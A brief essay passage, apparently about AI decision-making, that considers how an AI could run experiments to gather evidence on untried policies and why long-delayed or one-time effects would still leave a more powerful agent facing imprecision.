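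An AI could also create evidence by running experiments that people can't afford or haven't thought of, which would move some questions about untried policies up the table. Experiments would not help with effects that take centuries to appear, or with choices that can be made only once. A more powerful agent would also have more options with such delayed effects, so imprecision might matter to its decisions more often than to ours, even though it would know far more.
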